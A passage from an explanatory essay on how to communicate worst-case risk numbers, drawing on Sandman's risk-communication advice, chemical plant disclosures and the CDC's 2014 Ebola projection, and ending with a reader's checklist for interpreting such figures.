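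Sandman thinks the first reason is rarely true, because people could usually do something to prepare, and they will be furious if they find out later. He says real panic is very rare, and that officials who fear it are often afraid of disagreement. As for speculation, any discussion of risk is about things that might happen.

Sandman recommends telling people both how bad the outcome would be and how unlikely it is. Most people find it hard to keep both in mind and tend to stress whichever one the speaker neglects. American regulations required chemical plants to tell their neighbours about the worst accident that could happen at the plant. In his experience, when managers insisted that such an accident was very unlikely, neighbours insisted on how terrible it would be. When managers instead dwelt on how many people could die, someone in the audience would ask, "But isn't that really unlikely?"

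Sandman is drawing on his experience as a consultant rather than on an experiment, and he acknowledges that some people may find the tactic manipulative. He also cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies in which discussing the worst case lowered people's estimates of how likely it was. Slovic and colleagues feared that talking about remote dangers would have the opposite effect. But the neighbours also heard what to do in an emergency and how the plant would respond. Someone who sees "4 billion dead" on a placard gets neither kind of information and can't ask the speaker a question.

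There is a good argument for withholding numbers that readers cannot check. A chemical company can map the area its gas would reach and count the people who live there, and critics can check the map. The actuaries' table had no comparable calculation for deaths, so readers could not tell whether 4 billion was too high or too low. An honest label could not have supplied the missing analysis. The software engineer who asked experts to stop quantifying their "vibes" about AI made a similar objection.

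The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Sandman wants people to hear about disasters that experts already know could happen, and an expert can describe such a disaster without inventing a death toll. If the number comes from a calculation, even a crude one, it seems better to publish the calculation with it. If it is an expert's guess, it should come with a range and the expert's name. If nobody has worked it out, "There is no reliable estimate of how many people would die" is also a plain and worrying statement. A severity scale needs thresholds, but the death tolls can go in a separate table from the temperatures, so that nobody reads the deaths as a result of the temperatures.

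### A reader's checklist

In September 2014 Reuters wrote that the United States "forecasts more than 500,000 Ebola cases". Six questions are enough to find out what such a number means, and the CDC's paper and statements answered most of them:

| Question | Answer for the Ebola figure |
|---|---|
| What kind of figure is it? | A no-action scenario |
| Who produced it, and from what? | CDC modellers, from cases reported up to late August |
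| What has to happen first? | Nobody does anything more to stop the virus |
| What exactly does it count, and by when? | Reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 |
| How likely do its authors think it is? | "Very unlikely" once promised aid arrives, but with no percentage |
| What do they expect instead? | No central forecast, though the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in safer settings by late December |

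The last two answers are incomplete, and a reporter could have asked the CDC about them. The rest fit into one sentence:

"The CDC calculates that if nobody does more to stop Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone will have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January, but it considers this very unlikely because help is on the way."

That is too long for a headline. "Ebola could reach 550,000 cases if no more help comes" is not, and it keeps the condition.
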